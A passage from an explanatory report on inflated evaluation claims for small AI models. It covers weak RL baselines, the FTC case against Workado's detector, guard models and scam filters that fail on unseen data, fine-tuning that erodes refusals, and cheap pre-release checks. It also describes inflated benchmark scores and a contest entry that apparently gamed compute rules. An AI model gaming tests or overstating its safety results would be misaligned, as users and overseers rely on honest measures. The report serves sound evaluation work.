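| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 69.2 | 51.8 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 76.2 | 55.5 |

The researchers found no statistically significant improvement for Open-RS, but DeepScaleR's gains held up. They ran each model ten times on AIME 2024, and the base model's score had a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs, so its ten-run average has a standard error of about 1.5 points. By the same calculation, DeepScaleR's lead of 8.3 points over the base model is about three times the standard error of that lead, while Open-RS1's lead of 0.2 points is less than a tenth of its standard error.

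With one run per model, the comparison would be much less reliable. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so each correct answer is worth 3.3 points. A fine-tune exactly as good as its base model would still score at least 10 points higher about one time in ten, if both varied as much as these two did. Hardware also affects scores. An Open-RS model's scores on this test differed by up to 8 points between computer clusters, even when the researchers averaged several runs.

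Hochlehnert and colleagues don't establish which of these problems, if any, produced the original Open-RS result. They also confirmed considerable progress elsewhere. OpenThinker, trained on worked examples written by a larger model, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 12.3% for the model it started from.

A low score for the base model can also make an improvement look larger than it is. If a test program accepts answers only in a particular format, the base model may solve a problem and still get no credit. Training that teaches it the format will then look like an improvement in reasoning. Scam Sentinel's lead over its base model may have a similar cause.

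Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the starting scores in seven widely shared 2025 papers on reinforcement learning. In most of them, the score given for the model before this training was well below the one published by its maker or measured in a standardised test. Some of the trained models scored lower than their starting models did when tested correctly.

One of the papers reported that a Qwen maths model improved greatly even when the researchers rewarded its answers at random. They put the untrained model at about 49% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. The table shows what would remain of the gains if the higher starting score is right and the trained models' scores are also right:

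| What the training rewarded | Reported gain | Gain from a 64.3% start |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 21.4 points | About 6 points |
| Answers in the right format | 16.4 points | About 1 point |
| Correct answers | 28.8 points | About 14 points |

In the comments on the forum version, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM*, a reader objected to this kind of calculation because better test settings might also raise the trained models' scores, so the original gains could survive. Settling this would require testing both models in the same way. Chandak and colleagues agreed, but said that as far as they knew, the papers' teams had not released the trained models. The reader concluded that the papers contained too little evidence for their claims, not that the claims were false, which seems right.

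The low starting score is well established. One researcher worked on both the retest and the critique, so they aren't fully independent, but two other teams also measured about 64%. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since linked the field's conflicting results to how well the starting model already suits the task.

The seven papers weren't contest entries either, but posts about each got at least 50,000 views on X, and some got more than 500,000. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge the pressure to publish quickly in a fast-moving field. The attention and hurry resemble those of a contest. The papers' teams were presumably capable of running a fair comparison.

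### A student project sold as a general detector

Sometimes the builder reports a model's limits correctly and someone else leaves them out. For an undergraduate thesis, two students in Norway fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, to distinguish research abstracts written by people from those written by ChatGPT. *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* (Sivesind and Winje, 2023) reports 98.2% accuracy on abstracts like those the model was trained on. The students put the model on Hugging Face, where anyone could use it.

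Workado, an Arizona company then called Content at Scale, built its AI Content Detector on this model. It advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said the training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries. From September 2023 it sold unlimited use for $49 a month, mainly to marketers, students and other writers. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, alleges that the company had neither trained the model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers would submit, and relied on the students' results for academic text.

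The students had also published much worse results for non-academic text. Their best accuracy on a mix of human and machine-written examples was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the machine-written ones. Anyone at Workado could have found these figures without running any tests.

In its April 2025 press release announcing the case against Workado, the FTC gave the product's accuracy on general text as 53% and said it "did no better than a coin toss". But the complaint gives 53.2% as the recall and 74.5% as the accuracy, so the press release reported recall as accuracy. If both figures come from the same test, with equal numbers of human and machine-written texts, the model correctly identified about 96% of the human texts as human, compared with the half expected from a coin toss. The case doesn't depend on this mistake, since 74.5% is also far below 98.3%.

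The Commission approved the final order by three votes to none in August 2025. As the FTC describes it, Workado:

- may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless they are not misleading and it has reliable evidence at the time;
- must keep that evidence;
- must email eligible customers about the settlement;
- must report on its compliance after one year and then annually for three more.

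The FTC's summary of its settlement with Workado mentions no fine or refund, but each later violation could cost the company up to $53,088. Workado did not formally admit wrongdoing. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities* quotes the order's evidence standard, which requires proof "sufficient in quality, quantity, and timeliness". Workado must meet this standard each time it repeats a claim, so an old test of a detector may not be enough once newer chatbots write differently.

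The FTC brought the complaint against the seller, not the students, under the part of US law that bans deceptive practices in commerce. The case shows that careful documentation can fail to protect users when another company writes the advertisement. It doesn't settle what evidence a hobbyist needs before posting a free model.

A contest organiser can broaden a claim in much the same way as Workado did outside any contest. Google did so when it placed PathOS, a self-described research tool, in rural clinics.

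Detectors of machine-written text still have trouble with kinds of text they weren't trained on. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) describes an ordinary fine-tuned classifier that does well on held-out text from the same benchmark, but the paper still describes handling other kinds of text as an unsolved problem.

### Protection that does not carry over

The Norwegian students tested their detector on other kinds of text. A builder who tests only on familiar data may overclaim without noticing, because every calculation on the model card is correct. This is a particular risk with guard models, which screen messages to or from another model for dangerous content.

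*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much higher classifiers that detect malicious prompts score when the test examples come from the same datasets as the training examples. Fomin combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 examples in total. In the usual kind of test, where a classifier trains on some examples from every dataset and is tested on the rest, one classifier got an AUC of 0.996. Fomin then trained it repeatedly, each time leaving out one dataset and testing on that one, and the AUC fell to 0.912. This means it ranked a harmless prompt above a malicious one in 8.8% of pairs, up from 0.4%.

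The classifiers had partly learned to recognise the datasets. After Fomin merged two closely related datasets, six of the resulting 17 contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. If all the examples from an old collection of company emails are harmless, a classifier can label them correctly by recognising the email format. It would then be more likely to label a malicious email as harmless. Across four underlying language models, the AUC fell by 8 to 16.5 points. Fomin tried several standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight in training, but none closed the gap.

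Scam detectors can have the same problem. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (2026), Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to label messages "scam", "clean" or "uncertain". It correctly labeled 59% of their 300 test examples. A security company then tried it on 59,991 real examples, and its accuracy dropped to 39.3%. About 52% of those examples were scams, so a program that always answered "scam" would have been more accurate.

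Part of the drop may come from the different mix of labels, because the first test had equal numbers of each. But Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model that the researchers had not fine-tuned, scored 61.0% on their own collection and 59.6% on the company's. A builder who saw only the first results might reasonably have chosen BERT, which was nearly as accurate and much cheaper to run.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested deepfake detectors on images, audio and video that people had flagged as possibly fake. Open detectors had been almost perfect on the datasets in their original papers, but on this material their AUC fell by 45% for images, 48% for audio and 50% for video, and the best of them reached only 0.58. People tend to submit media that they can't judge themselves, so this test is probably harder than a random sample from social media would be. But it is more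 relevant to a fraud warning app, which adds little when the user can already hear that a voice is fake.

The size of the drop varies widely. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, the guard model that ranked first of nine on public prompts came fifth on 145 new ones, while another lost only 6.5 points. *Scam Shield* (2025) tested its fine-tuned Llama model on two more scam datasets and reported accuracies of 88% and 82%. These results are much more encouraging than BERT's, although accuracy alone doesn't show how many scams the model missed.

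Retests can go wrong too. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a rival guard model got a perfect F1 score on a test that overlapped with public data and an F1 of zero on 200 unseen prompts, and presents this as evidence of memorisation. But the rival was built to detect prompt injection, or text that tries to hijack a model's instructions, and the unseen prompts were plain requests, some harmful and some harmless. A detector could miss all the harmful ones because they weren't the kind of attack it was designed for.

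Weak baselines are a problem for critics as well as builders, because a careless retest can understate what an approach can do. In the first results on the deepfake collection, three fine-tuned open detectors reached 61% to 69% accuracy, compared with 82% for the best commercial one. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, tuned one of the open approaches more carefully and reached 81%, an improvement of 18 points.

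### Who checks, and how fast

The fourth premise of the case against contests is that nothing corrects a bad claim later. In that form it is false, as these cases show:

| Claim | Who exposed the problem | How long it took | Contest or ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection 70B's test scores | A testing company, a hosting company and forum users | A few days | No prize, but advertised as the top open model |
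| Open-RS's gains in maths | Academic researchers | Under four months | No prize, but standard maths benchmarks |
| Workado's 98% accuracy | The FTC, using the students' results | About 29 months after the first advertisements | None |

Some builders correct their own results before anyone else does. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a small guard model, reports that some of the test examples were also in the training data. Removing one affected category from a large test lowered the model's recall from 0.806 to 0.784. On another test, recall was 0.999, but the paper warns against treating that score as an independent measure of how well the model handles new attacks. These disclosures had very little effect on the model's ranking and made its other results easier to trust.

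Journalists did not verify the claims about Reflection 70B. VentureBeat accepted the builder's figures because it lacked the time and resources to run the tests, and it repeated the main claim in the headline of its launch story, *Meet the new most powerful open source AI model in the world*. News coverage still helped indirectly by bringing the model to the attention of people who could test it.

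A large company gets even closer scrutiny, while few people would notice if a student team changed a number on its model card. In September 2026, OpenAI withdrew and republished its announcement of GPT-6 Astra. Reporters had been trying the link on launch day, and Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that the new version had different figures, which seemed to favour the model. OpenAI said it had withdrawn the post for an unrelated reason.

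A scored competition with a hidden test checks each team's results independently, but judges in a hackathon like Gemma 4 Good don't necessarily rerun a team's safety test. A team could therefore win with an unverified detection rate and have no direct rival with a reason to check it.

### Why safety claims get fewer checks

Ability claims are easier to check than safety claims because they usually come with a standard test. Anyone with enough computing power could download the GSM8K questions and run them on Reflection 70B. To check a scam filter, an outsider needs recent scams, which Topcuoglu and colleagues say are hard to share because they contain personal details and victims may be embarrassed. Their largest test was possible only because a security company ran it on its own private data.

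People also have more reason to check a claim about ability than one about safety. If a new model is the best in the world, rival builders lose rank and hosting companies want to offer it. One hosting company spent days trying to make Reflection 70B work for its customers, and its technical chief became one of the model's most persistent critics. A false claim about a free scam filter doesn't take customers or rank from anyone in the same way.

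Safety failures can also be harder to see. A programmer finds out quickly when a model writes code that doesn't run. Someone whose filter misses a scam sees a message with no warning, and may not learn of the mistake until they have lost money. Even then, they would have to connect the loss to the filter and know where to report it. Most users never make the dangerous requests that would expose a false claim of harmlessness.

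Researchers do test safety models, as the guard and deepfake studies show, but they mostly choose well-known ones, so they are unlikely to test a model with fewer than 200 downloads. Overclaims about ability are also less likely to be corrected when few people know of the model. Reflection 70B attracted testers because its builder promoted it so heavily, and a less publicised overclaim about maths might have lasted for years.

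The fourth premise is therefore much more plausible for obscure safety claims than for prominent ability claims, whether or not a contest was involved. The evidence is indirect, because an uncorrected false claim looks the same as a true one until someone tests it.

A correction also has to reach the people who relied on the claim. Researchers who retest a model usually publish the result in a paper, while a builder looking for a spam detector on Hugging Face reads the original score on the model card. The FTC could make Workado email its customers, but a small builder who gives a model away often doesn't know who downloaded it, so a correction on the card may miss everyone already using the model.

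## Checks that a small release can afford

Few outsiders are likely to check a small model's safety claims after its release, so most of the checking has to happen before then. Builders and contest organisers can choose from several light checks that catch different mistakes. The table gives rough estimates of what each check requires from people who already know the tools.

| Check | Who does the work | Cost | Catches | Misses |
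|---|---|---|---|---|
| A structured safety document | The builder | One to three hours, plus any tests | Missing tests and copied claims | False or selective answers |
| A public record of test scores | The builder or an outsider | Minutes per score, once someone has run the test | Missing settings and conflicting scores | Harms that nobody tested |
| The same safety test on the base model and the fine-tune | The builder | A few hours on one graphics card | Refusals lost in fine-tuning | Harms outside the test |
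| Contest points for safety evidence | Builders and judges | About 20 minutes of judging per entry | Entries with no evidence | Mistaken or invented results |
| A rerun of the winners' tests | The organiser | About four hours per winner | Scores that nobody can reproduce | Problems in every other entry |

### A safety card that a fine-tune has to replace

Chae and colleagues, who counted safety words on popular model cards, also designed a form called the Safety Card for builders to publish with a model. It has nine numbered sections:

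| Section | What it contains |
|---|---|
| 0. Scope | A standard statement that the card discloses information and does not guarantee safety |
| 1. Identity and use | The model's version, size, training compute and access to tools, with its intended and discouraged uses |
| 2. Heritage | The exact base model, any merging or further training, other models that wrote or graded the training examples, and the sources of the data |
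| 3. Alignment | Each stage of safety training, whether people or AI models gave the feedback, and any deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour |
| 4. Observed behaviour | Responses to direct, reworded, role-play and multi-step harmful requests, with the test's size, judge and date, plus checklists on topics such as medical advice, self-harm, child safety and bias |
| 5. Benchmarks | Scores on standard safety tests (optional) |
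| 6. Limits and gaps | Known failures, untested uses and any shortage of resources that restricted the testing |
| 7. Notice to adapters | A warning that the safety results may not hold for modified versions |
| 8. Related documents | The licence, the policy on acceptable uses and any description of the training data |

Under section 7, a card covers only one release. Anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model "must update or replace" the card with new evaluations. They may refer to the base model's card but not copy it word for word. Chae and colleagues recommend at least a spot check of the main safety scenarios after any fine-tuning, and repeating the tests in section 4 after a significant change.

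If builders followed this rule, they could no longer present the base model's results as their own. But the Safety Card is only a proposal, and Hugging Face doesn't even require an ordinary model card.

Section 2 is probably the most useful for the time it takes, because the builder already knows most of the answers. Naming the exact version of the base model would also remove doubt in cases like the two fine-tunes in Han and Takahashi's sample that apparently started from Meta's raw model instead of the chat version. Software could copy part of this section from the base model entry on the Hugging Face model card.

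The card works less well for protection claims. Section 4 mostly covers how a model responds to harmful requests, so it has no obvious place for the 29 dangerous messages that Scam Sentinel missed. The builder would have to put them in section 6 or the optional section 5. Section 4 also has many tick boxes, such as "Refers users to medical professionals", which a builder can tick without reporting how often the model does this.

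### Public records of test scores

Hugging Face's Community Evals collects scores from model pages. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026), it keeps submissions under version control, so later changes to a score are recorded. This would help with one problem in the Reflection 70B case, where outsiders had trouble working out which version of the model had produced which result.

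Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* requires a record to include only the test, the task within it and the score. The date, the version of the test data, a link to the model's answers and notes on the set-up are optional. A builder can also run the test on Hugging Face's computing service with an approved testing tool and receive a "verified" badge. The badge is good evidence that the builder didn't invent the score, but it doesn't show whether the model had already seen the questions in training.

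Hugging Face has to approve a test before the test gets a leaderboard, and the examples in its documentation, such as GPQA and GSM8K, all measure ability. A team's own collection of 300 scam messages would not get one. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains that a model's builder can close or hide a score submitted by an outsider, which could keep an embarrassing safety score off the model's page.

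The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, collects scores in a more detailed format. Its database holds about 229,000 results for more than 22,000 models. The detail is useful because the same model can get very different scores on the same test. For example, different testers have reported 63.7 and 48.8 for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, describe a website that the coalition built on top of this database. For each score, the site shows four signals about the quality of the reporting. The EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* gives the current definitions:

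| Signal | What the software checks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record includes every relevant item from a list of eight, such as the testing program, its version and the settings for generating answers | Whether a rerun would give the same score |
| Completeness | How much information is available in 28 fields about the test, such as its purpose and limits | Whether the test is any good |
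| Provenance | Whether the developer, an outsider or both reported the score | Whether the outsider was really independent |
| Comparability | Whether reported scores differ by more than 5% of the scale | Whether the difference is just chance |

The comparability signal will produce many false alarms on small tests. Two honestly reported runs of the same model would differ by more than 5 points nearly half the time, given the spread between runs that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured on AIME 2024.

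Most public scores fail the reproducibility check. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of about 50,000 results lacked at least one item needed for a rerun. For 180 model-test pairs that both the developer and an outsider had reported, the developers supplied none of the basic settings and the outsiders supplied 17%. The site's newer front page, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, gives the share of results with a missing item as 78%. The coalition had changed its list of required items by then, so the drop doesn't show that reporting improved.

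These records take a small builder very little work, since software collects most of them from existing sources. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* adds a short checklist for the day of release, including the testing program's version, the random seeds, the exact test set and at least some results on safety, robustness or fairness. But the coalition also tells developers that the project treats any undisclosed detail as deliberate, "not an error". That is unfair to small builders, who may not know that a setting matters. Reuel and colleagues are more careful and allow for the possibility that nobody recorded the information.

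### The same test before and after fine-tuning

Neither a form nor a database can show whether fine-tuning weakened a model's refusals unless someone tests both versions. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), the makers of SafeTune, the library of safety repairs, report such tests for 16 fine-tunes, each trained on harmless data. The table shows the average refusal rate on seven tests before fine-tuning, and the change afterwards in percentage points:

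| Base model | Refusals before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Fifteen of the 16 fine-tunes refused less than their base models. A builder couldn't have predicted the drop from the type of data alone, because training on code lowered one model's score by 64.5 points and another's by only 0.3. Each result comes from a single training run, and safety scores can vary a lot between runs. The team trained every model for just one epoch, so some may have been near the early low point that Vishnubhotla and colleagues found.

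Tests of ability can fail to show that fine-tuning has made a model less safe. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Llama model on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its score on medical exam questions fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%.

One safety test isn't enough. The medical fine-tune of the larger Llama model refused 79.5% of the requests on HarmBench but only 22.1% of those on AdvBench, a similar test. A builder who ran only one of them, or published only the better score, could badly mislead readers.

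A project may also need its own test cases. The SafeTune team trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and the model's refusals of general harmful requests fell by only 4 points. On prompts about discriminatory lending, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, which the paper calls a "collapse". Every percentage reported for those prompts is a multiple of 1/24, so the team may have used just 24 of them, and the drop may have been from two refusals to none. The increase in answers that used characteristics such as sex or religion to justify a decision is more convincing. Their share rose from 67% to 96%, or from 16 to 23 answers if there were 24 prompts.

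The full set of tests has 4,015 harmful requests and 1,320 harmless ones that sound alarming, which show whether a model refuses too much. Testing both the base model and the fine-tune therefore means generating 10,670 answers. At one answer per second, that takes about three hours on one graphics card, plus time for other models to judge the answers.

SafeTune won't suit every small builder. Its licence allows free use for research, education and audits but prohibits commercial use, so a startup would have to pay or use other software. The published study doesn't cover long conversations or harmful images, and the tests can't check protection claims such as scam detection.

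### What a contest can verify

Contest organisers can ask for evidence without running any tests themselves. At the Gemma 4 Good Hackathon, judges would have needed about 530 hours, or more than 13 working weeks for one person, to spend 20 minutes on the safety evidence in each of the 1,600 entries. Rerunning the 14 winners' tests at four hours each would have taken 56 hours.

The organiser could combine the two in less time. A two-minute look at every entry, 20 minutes for each of the best 100 and four hours for each winner would take about 143 hours. Most losing entries would get little scrutiny, but they are less likely to find users through the contest.

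ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation that runs contests and leaderboards for reasoning puzzles, already reruns selected entries. Its tests measure ability, not safety, but the procedure would work for either:

1. The builder publishes the whole solution and supplies a Kaggle notebook that starts with one click.
2. The foundation's staff read the code to check that it follows the rules and doesn't send data to unknown services.
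3. They replace the public puzzles with hidden ones and run the notebook, which must finish within 12 hours.
4. They accept the new score if it is close enough to the score on the public puzzles. The permitted gap is 3, 10 or 15 percentage points, depending on the version of the test.

The foundation reimburses up to $2,500 in computing costs for each new high score that it reproduces. It doesn't verify most entries on its community leaderboard and tells builders to expect this. If it finds that someone manipulated a result, it can remove the score, announce the removal and ban the builder.

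The foundation's main contest relies more on automatic scoring. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams. The contest ranked teams on 120 puzzles during the competition and used another 120, which entrants never saw, to decide the final result. For the 2026 contest, which had $2 million in prizes, ARC Prize required teams to publish their solutions before receiving their official scores on the private puzzles.

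A hidden test can also expose entries that treat the public cases differently. The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge 2026, a separate contest on AIcrowd, evaluates each first-round entry on 50 public and 50 private neural networks. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, an entrant pointed out that one submission used the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. That gives the organisers something specific to investigate, though it doesn't prove cheating. According to *How exactly is phase 1 submission validation going to work?*, the organisers re-evaluate entries privately before the final standings and disqualify any that intentionally evaded the rules for counting computation.

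A hackathon with an open theme is harder to check in this way. All ARC Prize entrants solve the same kind of puzzle, so one hidden test set works for all of them. The Gemma 4 winners included a flood warning system, a pathology assistant and a tool for detecting cloned voices, each of which would need its own hidden test. Four hours is probably enough to rerun a team's own test, but not to collect new cases as well. The organiser could ask an expert in each field to supply 50 or 100 cases, or limit hidden tests to a single prize track.

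The organiser also needs to base the permitted gap on the size of the test. If a filter really catches 77% of scams, then more than half the time its recall on two separate sets of 125 scams will differ by more than 3 points. Allowing a gap of about 10 points would pass roughly 95% of honest results, but also some inflated ones.

Even a simple rerun requires the entry to work on another computer, and most entries in the NeurIPS Efficiency Challenge did not. ARC Prize avoids much of the work of fixing entries by sending back those that need manual repairs. Its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* also gives teams seven days after the deadline to attach their materials to write-ups competing for the grand prize. A hackathon could likewise ask only its finalists for test files and give them a week after the deadline to send them, so that preparing the files wouldn't take time away from building.

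### One day with one graphics card

The routine below is original to this report and draws on the guidance and evidence. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the time estimates assume a small text model and a builder who can already run it.

1. **State the use (half an hour).** Write down who will use the model, what they will give it and what harm a mistake could cause. Decide whether the claim is about harmlessness or protection, and choose the main measure before seeing any results.
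2. **Gather the cases (two and a half hours).** For a chatbot, collect 200 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that sound similar. For a scam filter, collect scams and genuine messages from a source that played no part in training. Don't use any of these cases to choose between versions of the model.
3. **Test both models (two hours, mostly waiting).** Run the base model and the fine-tune on the same cases with the same instructions. Use the file that people will download, including any compression.
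4. **Read the answers (an hour and a half).** Check every answer that the automated judge marked as a failure and a random 50 of the others. Correct the labels where the judge was wrong.
5. **Report counts and intervals (half an hour).** Give the number of cases as well as the percentages, for both models.
6. **List what you did not test (half an hour).** Include languages, types of user, long conversations and attempts to trick the model.
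7. **Publish the outputs (half an hour).** Add the test cases, the script and the software versions. Remove personal details, and replace dangerous answers with their labels.

Using the same cases for both models makes a small test more informative. Suppose the builder of the chemistry tutor gets these results on 200 harmful requests:

| | Tutor refuses | Tutor answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
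| Base model refuses | 148 | 22 | 170 |
| Base model answers | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

The tutor refuses 7 percentage points fewer requests than the base model. If the builder treats the two results as separate tests, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 15-point loss to a 1-point gain, so there may be no loss at all. But the models behaved the same way on 170 of the requests, and only the other 30 affect the comparison. If *b* is the number of requests that only the base model refused, *c* the number that only the tutor refused and *n* the total, the interval for the loss is

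(*b* − *c*)/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*

This gives a loss of between about 2 and 12 percentage points, so the fine-tuning probably weakened the refusals. The builder could try to repair the model, or release it with both counts on the model card (170 and 156 refusals out of 200) beside the list of what was not tested. The builder would have to repeat the test after any retraining.

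### Burden, box-ticking and false assurance

A day of testing is a lot to ask of volunteers. It would take up about 2% of the 46-day Gemma 4 Good Hackathon, but all of a one-day event. For a quick prototype that nobody else will use, a plain statement that it is untested is enough. The builder can run the full routine later if people start to rely on the model.

Reuel and colleagues argue that checklists take a lot of effort, duplicate other work and have historically seen little uptake. Their criticism also applies to the Safety Card, which runs to several pages. Chae and colleagues acknowledge research showing that compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to help people, but reply that those notices are for ordinary consumers, whereas most readers of model cards are technical. This is a fair reply for a developer choosing a base model, but a weaker one for a rural clinic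 that installs PathOS with two commands.

Builders who do fill in the form may treat it as box-ticking, especially if a contest gives points for it. This is harder if judges ask for the model's answers, because a builder who ran no tests will have none to show. Someone could still fabricate the answers, so the organiser needs to rerun at least the winners' tests.

Rewarding safety scores could also encourage builders to train on the public safety tests. The harmless requests in the routine expose a model that has learned to refuse everything. Hidden test cases help too, but they don't stay secret forever. ARC Prize sends some of its hidden puzzles to AI companies when it tests their models, accepts that a few may leak, and releases a new version of its test roughly every year.

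The most serious objection is that a light check could make people trust a model too much. The word "verified" already has several meanings. On Hugging Face, "verified" means the test ran on the company's own service. The EvalEval Coalition gives a verified checkmark to results submitted through an organisation's account, without rerunning them. At ARC Prize, "verified" means staff ran the entry on hidden puzzles. A parent or nurse who sees the word beside a model's name is unlikely to know which of these applies, and none of them means the model is safe to use.

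ARC Prize allows its badge only next to the score it verified. A safety badge could follow the same rule and include the use tested, the number of cases and the date, as in "caught 77 of 100 English scam texts, June 2026". The EvalEval Coalition warns policymakers that its records don't replace an audit and that a missing result is not evidence of safety.

### What EU law asks of people who modify open models

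Chae and colleagues explain that since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, to give documentation to businesses that build on them. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt if their makers publish the weights and information about the architecture and use. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a systemic risk, which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

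A builder who fine-tunes one of these models rarely takes on the provider's duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines from July 2025, the builder normally does so only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Even then, the duties cover only the modification.

Small builders are far below that threshold. Fine-tuning with three passes over 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each processes 7.5 million tokens. If the base model's maker trained it on a trillion tokens, the fine-tuning used less than a hundred-thousandth of the original computing power. The Act has separate rules for finished products in high-risk areas such as medical devices, and these can apply to a small company however little training it did.
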